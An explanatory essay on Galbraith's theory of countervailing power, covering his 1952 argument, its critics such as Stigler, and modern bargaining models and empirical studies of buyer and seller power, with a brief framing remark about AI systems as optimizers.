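# Countervailing power as a check among a few large firms or AI systems

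## Galbraith's argument that large buyers and unions restrain large sellers

Countervailing power is the restraint that one powerful party places on another from the opposite side of a deal. A supermarket chain exercises it when it bargains down a food manufacturer's price, and so does a union when it bargains with a steel company. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term in his 1952 book *American Capitalism*. Economists often use it more narrowly. Snyder (2008), in the dictionary entry *Countervailing Power*, defines it as the ability of large buyers in concentrated markets to extract price concessions from suppliers. He adds that the concept was controversial in Galbraith's day and still is.

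By the middle of the twentieth century, a few very large firms dominated many American industries, and standard theory implied that such firms would exploit their customers and workers. Galbraith thought they generally did so much less than the theory implied, because they had to deal with customers and workers who had also organized on a large scale. If he was right, a balance among a few large parties can provide the restraint that economists attribute to competition among many small ones. An optimizer is anything that steadily pushes some quantity up, whether or not it has a mind, so the term covers both a firm raising its profit and an AI system pursuing an objective. In either case, it matters what restrains optimizers once only a few large ones remain.

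### Competition among many small firms

The traditional case for competition relies on atomistic competition, in which a market has so many small participants that none can influence the price. If one wheat farmer among a hundred thousand holds back his whole crop to raise the price, he loses a year's income and the price does not move, because his crop is a negligible part of the supply. He lacks market power, the ability to move a price away from its competitive level and profit by it. However greedy he is, he can get richer only by growing wheat more cheaply or growing something that people value more, both of which benefit others.

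Economists make the point precise in the first welfare theorem. Suppose that every buyer and seller takes prices as given, that everything people care about has a market and a price (which rules out unpriced pollution, for example), that traders know what they are trading, and that people always want a little more of something. Then any market equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. An efficient equilibrium can still be unfair, as when one family owns nearly everything.

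Reisman (1980), in *Countervailing Power*, a chapter of his book on Galbraith, describes the widespread view that under free competition the state need do little beyond keeping law and order. On this view, competition already allocates resources well, and intervention would only create a new centre of power where power is otherwise dispersed and impersonal.

Sellers and buyers both have market power when they can influence prices rather than take them as given. A monopolist, the only seller, raises the price by selling less, and a monopsonist, the only buyer, lowers it by buying less. *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), treats buyer power as the mirror image of monopoly because the buyer forces the price below the competitive level. A large buyer is another problem under that definition, but Galbraith proposed that it might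 be a remedy for the power of a large seller.

### Restraint from the opposite side of the market

*The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter of *American Capitalism* in which Galbraith makes this argument, which depends on where restraint comes from. In the competitive account, it comes from rivals on the same side of the market. The nineteenth-century textile manufacturer who overcharged lost his customers to another manufacturer, and the employer who paid less than the prevailing wage lost his workers to other employers. Buyers in this account passively take the best bargain they can find, and their complaints protect them far less than other sellers' eagerness for their business.

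Galbraith argued that in the typical modern market of few sellers, strong buyers actively restrain the sellers. Competition stops doing so in these markets because new firms find it hard to enter and the existing ones settle into a convention against cutting prices. Economists had looked for restraint only among competitors, so they concluded that when competition faded, all effective restraint faded too. Galbraith replied that they had neglected the buyers' side of the market, where the same concentration that produced strong sellers had also produced strong buyers.

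Galbraith claimed that countervailing power is "self-generating", meaning that it arises in response to the market power it restrains. A seller with market power earns more than a competitive return. Its customers and suppliers therefore have a reason to protect themselves, and if they can organize, they may also take a share of the excess. Economists had long argued that monopoly profits attract new firms, which eventually compete those profits away. Galbraith thought that barriers to entry had disabled this process in concentrated industries, but that the profits still gave customers and suppliers a reason to organize.

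This is also why Galbraith rejected the existing term, bilateral monopoly, which means a single seller dealing with a single buyer. Economists had treated such a pairing as an accident, whereas he argued that power on one side of a market gives rise to power on the other. He granted that if strong buyers faced strong sellers only by chance, one could not claim much for the buyers as regulators. He also complained that rigid assumptions about monopolists' motives had made the study of bilateral monopoly unproductive. But in setting that literature aside, he gave up the only body of theory in which economists had tried to work out what price and quantity two such parties would settle on, and he put nothing comparable in its place.

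Galbraith's clearest case was the labour market. A customer of a steel mill around 1900 could buy elsewhere or do without steel, but a steelworker normally could not move and had to have work. As late as the early 1920s, the industry worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shift changed. Galbraith argued that the steel companies' power, more than any organizer's talents, ultimately brought the steelworkers' union into existence. He inferred that unions should be strongest where employers have market power, because workers there have the most to fear and the most to gain. The automobile, steel, rubber and electrical goods industries fitted this pattern. So did farming, where the typical employer had no market power and there was no union of any consequence. California was an exception that supported his argument, since large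 farmers there did have power over their workers and attempts to organize farm labour persisted.

Galbraith softened his claim about where strong unions arise. In the first edition, he wrote that as a general rule strong unions existed *only* where strong corporations served the market. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile essay from the Trotskyist left, quotes that edition at length. In the later text, Galbraith dropped the "only" and wrote that the strongest unions were found in those markets. Coal mining and clothing had powerful unions but weak, competitive employers. Galbraith explained these unions differently, saying they propped up prices for an industry too fragmented to do so itself. That may well be true, but it means that a strong union is not by itself a sign of countervailing power.

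Retailing mattered more to his general case because it connected bargaining between large firms to the ordinary shopper. Anyone with a little capital can open a shop, so rivals and newcomers constantly threaten a large retailer. Its advantage over small shops is its lower prices, which bring the sales volume that keeps its costs low. A supplier's price increase therefore hurts it badly, and a price cut is worth fighting for. Galbraith noted that the fight pays only when the supplier has gains from market power that a buyer can take away.

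Buyers for the large chains could put pressure on suppliers in several ways. They could start making the product themselves, as the food chains and Sears had done. They could buy from only one supplier, saving him the expense of selling and advertising, in return for a lower price. More commonly, they kept the supplier unsure of their future orders. A manufacturer who has planned his production, or even his investment, around one customer's orders suffers a prompt and heavy loss if those orders go elsewhere, and the fear of this is often enough to win concessions from him. He then often has to make some concessions to smaller customers too, or he will depend on the largest ones even more. Vance reports that one of Galbraith's examples was Sears, which bought car tyres at 29 to 40 per cent below the market price.

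In this way, Galbraith argued, large retailers wield power for consumers "by proxy". Scandinavian consumers had organized cooperatives to stand up to the cartels, and people who admired those cooperatives were often unwilling to see a private chain in the same role. Galbraith thought the difference was slight. American consumer cooperatives had stayed small because they could not compete with the food chains, and he inferred that the chains did the job about as well. But a cooperative's failure to undercut a chain shows only that the chain's prices are hard to beat, not how much of the supplier's discount the chain has kept. Settling that requires evidence from the grocery trade of how the chains treated their suppliers and customers.

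Galbraith's argument implies that antitrust law may remove a restraint on powerful sellers if it targets all large firms, because some buyers grew large in response to those sellers' power. Vance relates that Galbraith thought it a mistake to prosecute the grocery chain A&P. Galbraith also opposed the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against discriminatory discounts, because it did not distinguish original power from power that develops in response to it.

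### The limits he admitted

Galbraith conceded that in some industries no countervailing power had appeared. The car and oil companies had extended their own distribution to the consumer, so no powerful independent retailer stood between them. Other manufacturers sold through small dealers who depended on them and could not resist them. A few market positions were so strong that even strong buyers had no effect on them.

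The most interesting of these examples is house building, where thousands of small builders bid against one another and the results were still poor. Critics blamed the high price of houses on collusion among builders, unions and local politicians. Galbraith doubted that ending all of this collusion would change the price of a new house much, because each builder would still buy materials in small lots from suppliers with market power and would be in a similarly weak position when dealing with organized labour. Competition among builders passes their costs on to the house buyer but does nothing to lower what they pay for materials and labour. This was a conjecture rather than a measurement, though the logic is sound as far as it goes.

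Farming exposed a weakness in the claim that countervailing power generates itself. In passages that Vance reproduces, Galbraith explained why farmers' selling cooperatives had mostly failed to exercise market power. Such a cooperative raises prices by holding produce back, but it cannot control what its members grow, and a farmer who stays outside can sell everything at the higher price. Buying cooperatives did much better because they could deny outsiders the savings. Farmers who sold to large packers and canneries therefore had a strong incentive to organize but mostly could not until the federal government stepped in. Galbraith accepted this and regarded government support for a weaker side's bargaining power as legitimate. But the case shows that the threat of market power and the reward for resisting it are not enough to produce countervailing power. The threatened group must also be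 able to stop its own members from enjoying the benefit without sharing the cost, and the market power it faces does not give it that ability.

The most serious limit on countervailing power is that it depends on the state of demand. A buyer can threaten a seller only if losing the order would hurt the seller. When demand exceeds what industry can supply, the seller can always find another customer, and Galbraith held that countervailing power then "does not function at all" as a restraint. Competition still restrains sellers in a boom, because a seller in a competitive market who charges more than the going price loses customers.

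Bargaining between unions and employers goes wrong in a more troubling way. An employer resists a wage increase when demand is weak, because he must pay for much of it himself. When demand is strong, he can recover the cost from his customers. Galbraith wrote, in a passage that Vance quotes, that union and employer then have no real quarrel and benefit from forming a coalition and passing the cost on in higher prices. This is collusion in the sense that parties expected to restrain one another act together instead, even without a secret meeting. The steel dispute of 1952 partly fits this pattern. *Competition, Monopoly and Countervailing Power* (Adams 1954) reports that the government eventually authorized a price increase of $5.65 a ton, not the $12 Adams had given in an earlier article. Customers thus paid more for steel after a dispute about wages, although government control of prices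 makes the example imperfect.

Galbraith finished his book after the Korean War had begun, and he expected inflation to be the more likely danger in the years ahead. His forecast implied that countervailing power would often not work.

### What the critics said

The book sold well, but economists received it coolly. Calvin Hoover, then head of the American Economic Association, suggested a reception in its honour. Galbraith recalled that others vetoed the idea, and the association instead added a special session to its annual meeting in December 1953. At lunch on the day of the session, he overheard someone at the next table say that it was time to go and "hear them kill off Galbraith". Two months earlier, Simon Whitney (1953) had criticised the theory in *Errors in the Concept of Countervailing Power*, a sixteen-page article in the *Journal of Business*.

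George Stigler, an economist later associated with the University of Chicago, raised the objection that has lasted. He told the session that nobody had explained why two concentrated sides should in general "eliminate, and not merely redistribute, monopoly gains". Suppose a canner makes a tin of soup for 60 cents and charges grocers a dollar, but a very large chain pays only 80 cents. The canner loses 20 cents of monopoly gain on each tin it sells to the chain. If the chain does not lower its shelf price, it keeps the 20 cents and shoppers are no better off.

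Some of Galbraith's own language suggests that countervailing power only redistributes the gains from market power. He wrote that it "neutralizes" market power, but also that successful unions share in the fruits of that power. The first edition claimed more for retailing, where Galbraith wrote that when a powerful buyer forces down a monopolist's price, sales grow and the economy makes better use of labour and materials. He added that nobody could suppose this to happen with precision. Stigler wanted an explanation of how the bargain would lead to larger sales. As Vance quotes him, he called the concept "a dogma, not a theory", and held that the existing theory of bilateral monopoly only contradicted it.

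Early statistical studies compared suppliers' profits or markups across industries according to how concentrated the suppliers were. When economists added the concentration of buyers, Snyder reports, they often found that suppliers earned significantly less where buyers were concentrated. This supports Galbraith's claim that large buyers restrain suppliers, but it does not answer Stigler, because suppliers' margins fall whether buyers keep the gain or pass it on to the public. More than half a century later, Snyder still found it unclear whether and how large firms pass wholesale discounts on to consumers, and he attributed the lack of an agreed theory to the difficulty of modelling bargains between few buyers and few sellers. *Incomplete Information and IO* (Loertscher and Marx, 2020) gives a partial formal answer, with models in which making the two sides' bargaining strength more equal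 can raise the total gain from trade.

Galbraith's paper at the same session made a substantial concession. Critics had asked why a retail chain would pass its gains on to its customers, and his book had answered by pointing to how costs behave in retailing. In the text that Vance quotes, he granted that the critics were probably right and that the cause was competition, since retailing was still easy to enter. He said he had been reluctant to admit that he was relying on competition at that point in his argument. The concession means that countervailing power benefits consumers only while the large buyer has rivals of its own. Rivalry among sellers seems to help as well. Galbraith himself remarked that a strong buyer gains by playing suppliers off against each other, and later studies of drugs and hospital services that Snyder cites found discounts for large buyers only where suppliers competed.

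Galbraith also changed the standard by which he wanted readers to judge countervailing power. He had implied that the test was lower prices for consumers, but he now said that social peace was a better test. A rich society could afford more expensive coal and clothing, he argued, if the higher prices prevented disorder in the coalfields and destitution in the sweatshops. This view is respectable, and it suits unions much better than the consumer test does. But anyone who accepts it is now arguing that some groups deserve a larger share even if buyers pay for it, rather than that countervailing power does for buyers what competition did.

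Vance took this as proof that the whole doctrine aimed to soften the class struggle. He argued that unions grew out of the conflict between workers and owners, and pointed to the coal and clothing unions, which had flourished without facing any giant employer. He saw a dispute between Sears and a tyre manufacturer as one within the capitalist class, which could have no profound social consequences. He also argued that countervailing power, because it stopped working during inflation, was of little use in an economy that he expected to stay on a war footing. His points about coal and inflation are good and do not depend on his Marxism. His charge of fraud is less convincing, since he took most of the damaging admissions from Galbraith's own pages. At the other end of the political spectrum, David McCord Wright, a discussant at the 1953 session, called Galbraith one of the most effective enemies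 of capitalism and democracy.

In the later version of his chapter, Galbraith complained that critics had used exceptions to deny that countervailing power existed at all. By that reasoning, he wrote, one could deny the existence of competition by finding one monopoly. This is a fair reply to critics who listed exceptions, since a tendency can be real and still fail in some markets, such as house building. But in the first edition he had also claimed that countervailing power covers *most* positions of market power in consumer goods, and only a count of markets could confirm that. His reply also doesn't address Stigler's objection, which concerns the markets where a strong buyer does face a strong seller and countervailing power was supposed to work.

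In *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a review for a Danish economics journal, Meissner (1953) was friendlier to the book than the economists were, but raised a political problem they had not addressed. Meissner saw in the book the basis for a new laissez-faire, in which governments stand back and let organized groups balance one another, but recognized that Galbraith did not go that far and gave government the duty of strengthening weak parties. The problem was that power blocs often try to take over the government, and a bloc that succeeds can suppress whatever might have countered it. A balance among large groups therefore needs rules about the means they may use and somebody outside those groups to enforce them.

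### Galbraith's later view

Galbraith himself moved away from the idea. His next major work on the American economy, *The Affluent Society* (1958), dropped the question of how industrial giants balance one another, as a reviewer for The New York Review of Books observed in June 1967. The book looked instead to deliberate government action to correct the neglect of public services. *The New Industrial State* (1967) went further, arguing that the large corporation planned its own surroundings, managed consumers' wants through advertising and relied on the government to keep total demand high. Galbraith had presented the union in 1952 as the chief example of a check on the corporation, but the 1967 book treated the union contract as one of the devices by which the corporation rid itself of uncertainty about labour.

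In his review *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, the leading British Marxist Miliband (1968) wrote that Galbraith had come to discard countervailing power. Galbraith now saw unions as in decline, consumers as prisoners of wants that advertising had induced, and no other interest as comparable in importance to the five or six hundred largest corporations. The book under review gave figures showing that the fifty largest industrial corporations held over a third of all American manufacturing assets in 1962. Galbraith now thought the check on these firms' abuse of power lay inside them, in the "technostructure", his word for the large body of specialists and managers who in his view made the real decisions and cared more for security and growth than for maximum profit. Miliband thought this nonsense and held that the men at the top still decided. The *New York Review* critic, though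 far more sympathetic, also believed that directors and a few large shareholders still had the final say.

Later writers disagree about whether Galbraith worried too much or too little about corporate power. In a post marking the fiftieth anniversary of *The New Industrial State*, the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) argued that his worries about unchecked corporations had proved largely wrong. Pressman (2024), in *Galbraith and Economic Power*, found him too hopeful about the ability of both the market and the government to counter corporate power.

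In a new introduction to a later edition of *American Capitalism*, Galbraith returned to the core of his old thesis, that the best answer to economic power was to build power against it. He described the trade union as an equalizing force in the labour market and the chain store as the best reply to the big food companies. When he reprinted the chapter in 2001, he added Wal-Mart to his examples and admitted that in 1952 he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

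## Price and output when one large seller bargains with one large buyer

Stigler asked why a strong buyer should do more than take a share of a strong seller's monopoly gains. The answer depends on whether the two firms' relative strength changes how much they trade. If they trade the same quantity whoever is stronger, bargaining power only moves money between them. If the quantity changes, so do the price consumers pay and the total gain from the trade.

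The older theory of bilateral monopoly had difficulty explaining how much the two firms would trade. At almost any wholesale price, the seller and the buyer want to trade different quantities, and they cannot both control the amount. Toxvaerd, in *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited*, traces this difficulty to Arthur Bowley's work in the 1920s. Economists mostly avoided the problem by assuming that one firm names the price and the other responds to it.

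### When one side names the price

Suppose a single manufacturer makes a product and a single supermarket chain sells it to the public. The chain can sell q units at a price of p = 100 − q. The manufacturer's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises with output and equals 20 + q. The chain's only cost is the wholesale price it pays the manufacturer.

If many small firms competed at both stages, they would increase output until consumers would pay no more for another unit than it cost to make. This happens where 100 − q = 20 + q, which gives q = 40 and p = 60. Total surplus, the value of the goods to consumers minus the cost of producing them, is then at its maximum of 1,600. At a lower output, firms don't make some units that consumers value above their cost. The gap between value and cost grows by 2 for each unit that output falls below 40, so an output of q loses (40 − q)²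 of surplus.

In the next case, the manufacturer sets the wholesale price and the chain decides how much to buy. The chain is a monopolist towards shoppers. To sell one more unit it must lower its price on all of them, so an extra unit adds only 100 − 2q to its revenue. It buys until this falls to the wholesale price w, so w = 100 − 2q. The manufacturer must likewise lower its wholesale price on every unit to sell one more. Its revenue is 100q − 2q², so an extra unit adds 100 − 4q. Its profit is highest where this equals its marginal cost, 100 − 4q = 20 + q. Output is then 16, the wholesale price is 68 and shoppers pay 84.

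This is double marginalization, the extra loss of output when two successive firms each add a markup. The manufacturer charges 68 for a unit that costs 36 to make, and the chain adds another 16. When setting its price, each firm ignores the profit the other loses if a higher price reduces sales. The lost surplus is 24², or 576.

If the chain sets the wholesale price instead, the manufacturer supplies units until its marginal cost reaches that price, so w = 20 + q. To get one more unit, the chain must pay slightly more for every unit. Its total bill is 20q + q², so an extra unit adds 20 + 2q. The chain therefore stops buying where 100 − 2q = 20 + 2q, which gives an output of 20, a wholesale price of 40 and a final price of 80. The chain has cut the wholesale price from 68 to 40 and keeps most of the difference, because it holds that price down by buying less than it otherwise would. Economists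 call this the monopsony distortion. The lost surplus is 400.

A single company that owned both businesses would set the extra revenue from shoppers equal to the true cost of production, 100 − 2q = 20 + q, which gives an output of 26.7 and a price of 73.3. It is still a monopolist, so 178 of surplus is still lost, but it adds only one markup. As separate firms, the manufacturer and the chain reach the same output when their strengths balance exactly, which in this example requires a buyer's bargaining weight of two thirds.

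| | Output | Wholesale price | Final price | Manufacturer's profit | Chain's profit | Consumers' surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 40 | 60 | 60 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Seller dictates | 16 | 68 | 84 | 640 | 256 | 128 | 576 |
| Buyer dictates | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| Exact balance | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 356 | 711 | 356 | 178 |

### Bargaining over the price

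In most real negotiations, neither the seller nor the buyer simply dictates the price. Toxvaerd cites a 1989 count of at least a dozen textbook treatments that placed the negotiated result between the outcome when the seller sets the price and the outcome when the buyer does. In the example, that would mean an output between 16 and 20, which differs from the result in formal bargaining theory.

Economists usually use a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. In its general form, the two firms agree on the wholesale price that maximizes

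(buyer's gain)^β × (seller's gain)^(1 − β)

Here β is the buyer's bargaining weight, a number from 0 to 1, and each firm's gain is its profit minus its outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. If two people divide $100 with equal weights and would otherwise get nothing, each gets $50. If one of them could get $20 elsewhere, that person gets $20 plus half of the remaining $80, or $60 in total. Nobody can observe the weight directly. *Markups, Markdowns, and Bargaining in a Vertical Supply Chain* (Avignon, Chambolle and colleagues, 2025) shows that a game in which a lottery decides who makes the final take-it-or-leave-it offer can reproduce any Nash bargain, so a buyer's weight is something like its chance of making that offer.

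In the example, both outside options are zero. Suppose first that the chain chooses the quantity after the firms agree on a price. It buys until w = 100 − 2q, as before, so its profit is q² and the manufacturer's is 80q − 2.5q². Maximizing Nash's formula with these profits gives q = 16(1 + β). A stronger chain gets a lower wholesale price, buys more and charges shoppers less, as Galbraith claimed.

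If the manufacturer chooses the quantity, then w = 20 + q. Its profit is q²/2, the chain's is 80q − 2q², and the formula gives q = 20(2 − β). A stronger chain gets a lower wholesale price, and the manufacturer responds by making less, so an increase in buyer power has the opposite effect on shoppers from when the chain chooses the quantity. The two expressions for q are equal only at β = 2/3, where both give the joint-monopoly output of 26.7.

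Much depends on who chooses the quantity. Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, let the bargaining weight determine this. They assume that neither firm will trade if it would lose money on the last unit. At a wholesale price of 60, the chain wants 20 units and the manufacturer would supply 40, so they trade 20. At a price of 40, the chain wants 30 and the manufacturer will supply only 20, so they still trade 20. Avignon and colleagues get the same pattern by assuming that the firm willing to trade less determines the quantity. Under both approaches, the weaker firm chooses the quantity, because trading less is its only remaining defence against a bad price.

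Output then rises from 16 to 26.7 as the buyer's weight goes from zero to two thirds, and falls back to 20 as the weight goes to one. Equal weights give 24. The public is therefore better off when power is balanced than when either firm dominates, but even the best balance only matches the outcome of a merger between the manufacturer and the chain. Shoppers would still pay 73.3, compared with 60 under competition.

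Neither firm has a reason to stop at exact balance. If the chain moves from there to full control, it gains 89, while the manufacturer and the shoppers together lose 311. The manufacturer would gain 284 by moving the other way. Galbraith claimed that countervailing power generates itself, but he gave no reason why it should stop growing at the amount that maximizes output.

### What the result depends on

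These conclusions depend on the assumption that firms refuse to lose money on their last unit. Toxvaerd drops this assumption and gives one firm a fixed right to choose the quantity. If the chain always chooses, a chain with all the bargaining power sells 32 units at 68, which is better for shoppers than exact balance. The manufacturer sells every unit to the chain at 36, although the last one costs 52 to produce, and just breaks even because its early units cost less than that. If the manufacturer always chooses, a manufacturer with all the bargaining power produces the full competitive output of 40 and leaves the chain with no profit.

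Demirer and Rubens find such outcomes implausible in many settings. A union would have to persuade some members to work for less than the lowest wage they would otherwise accept, and a plant manager would have to run the plant at a loss for the good of the company. They accept that a firm with a single plant, or one that has already sunk its investment, might still operate at a loss. Sometimes the contract specifies who chooses the quantity. In one contract they cite, a buyer called Proseeds agreed to take a cooperative's entire grass-seed output for two years at a fixed price.

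The other important assumption is that the firms negotiate only a price per unit. If they negotiate price and quantity together, they choose 26.7 units whatever their bargaining weights, because that output gives them the most profit to divide. The weights determine only how they split the 1,067 in profit, through a wholesale price anywhere from 33.3 to 73.3. A contract with a fixed fee and a separate price per unit has the same effect. Stigler is right that under such contracts bargaining power redistributes monopoly gains and does nothing for the shopper. Collard-Wexler, in *Discussion of "Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power"*, observes that economists have focused mainly on contracts of this kind, which rules out much of the discussion of whether one firm's power offsets the other's.

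Many firms nevertheless trade at a simple price per unit, and Demirer and Rubens suggest that the weaker firm may prefer this. With a buyer's weight of 0.9, the manufacturer in the example earns 242 under a simple price, because it can still hold back supply. If it negotiated the quantity as well, it would get a tenth of the joint profit, or 107. The chain could promise to bargain less hard in return for a better contract, but the manufacturer would have no reason to believe that promise.

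Adding rival buyers can raise output more than adjusting the balance of power between one buyer and one seller. Toxvaerd extends the model to several firms at each stage. With the numbers used here, if the buyers set the wholesale price, two competing chains sell 26.7 units in total. A single chain in exact balance with its supplier sells the same amount, which is the most that adjusting the balance can achieve. Three chains sell 30, and output approaches the competitive 40 as their number grows. If the manufacturer sets the price, competition among the chains removes only their own markup, and output never rises above 26.7.

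### The efficient level of buyer power

Demirer and Rubens call the weight at which output peaks the efficient level of buyer power and write it β*. It is efficient only for the two firms, since it maximizes their joint profit. Below it, the seller's markup is holding output down and a stronger buyer reduces that markup. Above it, the buyer is holding output down by forcing the price towards the seller's cost, and a stronger seller would help. The formula is short:

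β* = slope of demand ÷ (slope of demand + slope of the seller's average cost)

In the example, the final price falls by 1 for each extra unit and average cost rises by a half, so β* is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. If consumers' demand responds less to price, the demand curve is steeper and the seller's markup does more damage, so the buyer needs more power to offset it. If the seller's costs rise faster, the buyer gains more by cutting its purchases, so the seller needs more power. Doubling the slope of marginal cost in the example would lower β* to one half.

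Two groups of economists have long disagreed about buyer power because each has usually assumed an extreme case that rules out the distortion the other studies. Those who study bargains between firms have usually assumed that the seller can make any quantity at the same unit cost. A buyer then cannot lower that cost by purchasing less, so β* is 1 and buyer power never does harm. Labour economists have usually assumed that the employer sells its product at a fixed market price, so β* is 0 and any power on the employer's side reduces employment.

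Rising costs seem to be common enough for the middle cases to matter. Demirer and Rubens cite estimates that manufacturers' costs tend to rise with output, especially in the short run. A group of suppliers that bargains together also has rising costs, because costs differ among its members. Using United States import data, Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2025) find in *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade* that importers have substantial bargaining power and that their suppliers' costs rise steeply, a combination in which a powerful buyer can do damage.

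For merger policy, this means that the strength buyers gain by merging may help or harm. In the example, a merger that raised the buyer's weight from 0.5 to 0.65 would increase output from 24 to 26.4, but one that raised it to 0.9 would go past the point where output peaks and reduce output to 22. Both calculations leave out any increase in the merged buyer's power over its own customers.

### Texas coal and Chinese tobacco

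Demirer and Rubens measured these effects using coal sold to power stations in Texas from 2005 to 2014. Nine mining firms supplied two power companies, usually under contracts lasting a little over a year. It was unclear in advance which side's market power mattered more. American antitrust officials had worried about the mines, academics had worried about the power companies in several studies, and the available contracts fixed quantities in more than one way.

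To build a cost curve, the researchers estimated each mine's costs from wages, output per worker and an engineering guide to the cost of materials, then ranked each firm's mines from cheapest to most expensive. For the demand curve, they calculated how much demand the smaller generators left for the power companies each hour. For the outside option, they assumed that a power company whose negotiation failed would buy coal on the spot market at a higher and less predictable price. They then solved the bargaining model for each possible weight and kept the weight whose predicted coal price was closest to the actual one.

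The weaker party's market power can do most of the harm in a negotiation. The buyers' average bargaining weight was 0.75, so the power companies were usually stronger than the mines. In all but five of the trading relationships, the buyer still had less than the efficient level of power, β*, which was close to one because many mines could expand at nearly constant cost and the power companies faced fairly unresponsive demand. In their October 2025 version, Demirer and Rubens attribute 74.9 per cent of the distortion to the market power of the mines and the rest to the power companies.

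Coal output was 8.03 per cent below the level that would have maximized the two sides' joint profit. Texans did not use less electricity, since demand hardly responds to price in the short run, but costlier plants generated more of it. The 8 per cent is measured against the joint-profit level, so it leaves out any loss to the public from the power companies' markup to electricity buyers. In the worked example, this is like comparing output with 26.7 rather than 40.

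The estimates support the model in two ways. With a few exceptions, firms traded less than the joint-profit quantity, as the model implies. The estimated loss was also smaller for a mining firm and customer with a common owner, at 3.5 per cent against 14.7 per cent for the other pairs, even though the researchers had not built any advantage from common ownership into their calculations. Other parts of the study are less secure. The data for these years did not show the form of the contracts, so the researchers based their assumption of a simple price per ton on a trend that ended in 2000. They also did not model the railways that carried the coal, and they acknowledge that some of the markup they attribute to the mines may belong to the railways. I trust the finding that the mines had the larger share more than I trust the figure of 74.9 per cent.

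Demirer and Rubens considered a hypothetical cooperative of tobacco farmers in China, where many small farmers sell leaf to a few cigarette manufacturers. They combined an earlier estimate of how farmers respond to the leaf price with a separate estimate of how smokers respond to the cigarette price, and got a β* of 0.92. (The same method gives 0.42 for American construction workers.) The supply of leaf responds weakly to its price, which by itself would favor giving farmers more bargaining power. But smokers' demand also responds weakly to price, so the manufacturers already charge a high markup, and a cooperative would add another. Unless the cooperative's bargaining weight was below 0.08, it would push output below the joint-profit level.

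That claim concerns the quantity of cigarettes and is little help in deciding whether the farmers ought to organize. A cooperative would raise their income, and Demirer and Rubens take no position on how to weigh one side's gains against the other's. They also set aside other harms from the manufacturers' power, such as production going to the wrong firms. Most governments would also not object to people smoking less. Galbraith's later defence of countervailing power, that a fairer division can justify higher prices, fits this case better than his original one.

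### Longer supply chains

Avignon and colleagues model a seller that is itself a large buyer, such as a dairy that buys milk from many small farmers. The dairy has market power over the farmers, and the retailer it sells to has market power over shoppers. When bargaining power between the dairy and the retailer is exactly balanced, they again behave like a single merged firm. If the dairy is too strong, shoppers face two successive markups, and if the retailer is too strong, farmers face two successive reductions in the price of milk. Output falls in both cases, which hurts both farmers and shoppers. Avignon and colleagues infer that a minimum price for farm goods could benefit both groups, and that one cannot judge a cut in wholesale prices without knowing which firm was too strong initially.

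Suppose the manufacturer's costs in the worked example rise because it has to pay farmers a higher price as it buys more. Competition at every stage would then produce 53.3 units rather than 40, since no firm would hold back purchases to keep the farm price down. An exact balance between the two large firms would still produce 26.7 units, but this would now lose a quarter of the possible surplus instead of a ninth, and the farmers would bear part of the loss.

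By contrast, *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026) shows that adding buyer power can increase distortions when firms throughout a network have power over both the prices they pay and the prices they charge, provided that the network is symmetric enough. Price changes pass along the chain, so a firm that raises its price loses less trade than it would if other prices stayed fixed. This encourages both sellers and buyers to take wider margins. The paper does not model each negotiation in detail, on the grounds that an analyst of a large network can rarely observe who made which offer. This disagreement is a reason not to apply the result for one buyer and one seller to a whole economy.

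### When neither side knows the other's limit

In all of these models, each firm knows the other's costs and revenues. A buyer who knows the lowest price a supplier would accept can demand it without risking the deal. Real negotiators have to guess, and a powerful one is tempted to demand so much that the deal may fail. Loertscher and Marx (2022) model this problem in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Applications to Mergers, Investment, and Vertical Integration*. In their model, the market maximizes a weighted sum of the firms' expected gains, with bargaining power as the weights. It must do so without giving any firm a reason to lie, forcing any firm to trade at a loss, or using outside money.

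Balanced bargaining power can increase the total gain from trade, as a simple example shows. A supplier's cost of making an item and a buyer's valuation of it are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each knows only his own figure. If they traded whenever the valuation exceeded the cost, their average combined gain would be 16.7. When the supplier can name a final price, he asks for too much. With a cost of 40, he asks for 70 and loses the sale if the buyer values the item at between 40 and 70. The average gain falls to 12.5, and it is the same when the buyer names the price. When the two have equal bargaining power, the best arrangement lets them trade whenever the valuation exceeds the cost by at least 25, and the average gain is 14.1.

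A merger can therefore increase the total surplus if it makes the weights more equal, for instance when suppliers facing a dominant buyer combine. A merger that leaves the weights unchanged lacks this benefit. In Loertscher and Marx's work, a merged firm without cost savings produces at the lower of its two parts' costs, so it is no more efficient than they were. Loertscher and Marx also find no basis for presuming that a merger between a buyer and its supplier raises the total surplus, although with full information such a merger reliably removes the second markup.

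This partly answers Stigler, because under a simple price per unit, output depends on which side is stronger, and under private information, worthwhile deals fail when one side is too strong. Both reasons apply only when a change in power makes the parties more evenly matched, so they do not show that countervailing power helps in general. They also do not show that it eliminates monopoly gains. The best outcome under a simple price is a well-run joint monopoly, and in the private-information example, even equal weights leave about a sixth of the possible gain unrealized.

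Loertscher and Marx (2019) asked in *Merger Review for Markets with Buyer Power* whether a strong buyer needs to worry when its suppliers merge. Companies often tell antitrust authorities that it does not. Suppose that a buyer values a part at 100 and that two suppliers have costs anywhere between 0 and 100. A buyer with no power has to accept the result of an auction, in which it pays the loser's cost and gains 33.3 on average. If the suppliers merge, no rival bid remains and it gains nothing. A powerful buyer can refuse to pay more than 50 and gains 41.7 on average. After the merger, it lowers its limit to about 42 and still gains 38.5. Power protects the buyer from most of the harm, but the merger cannot make it better off, because it could already have treated the two suppliers as one.

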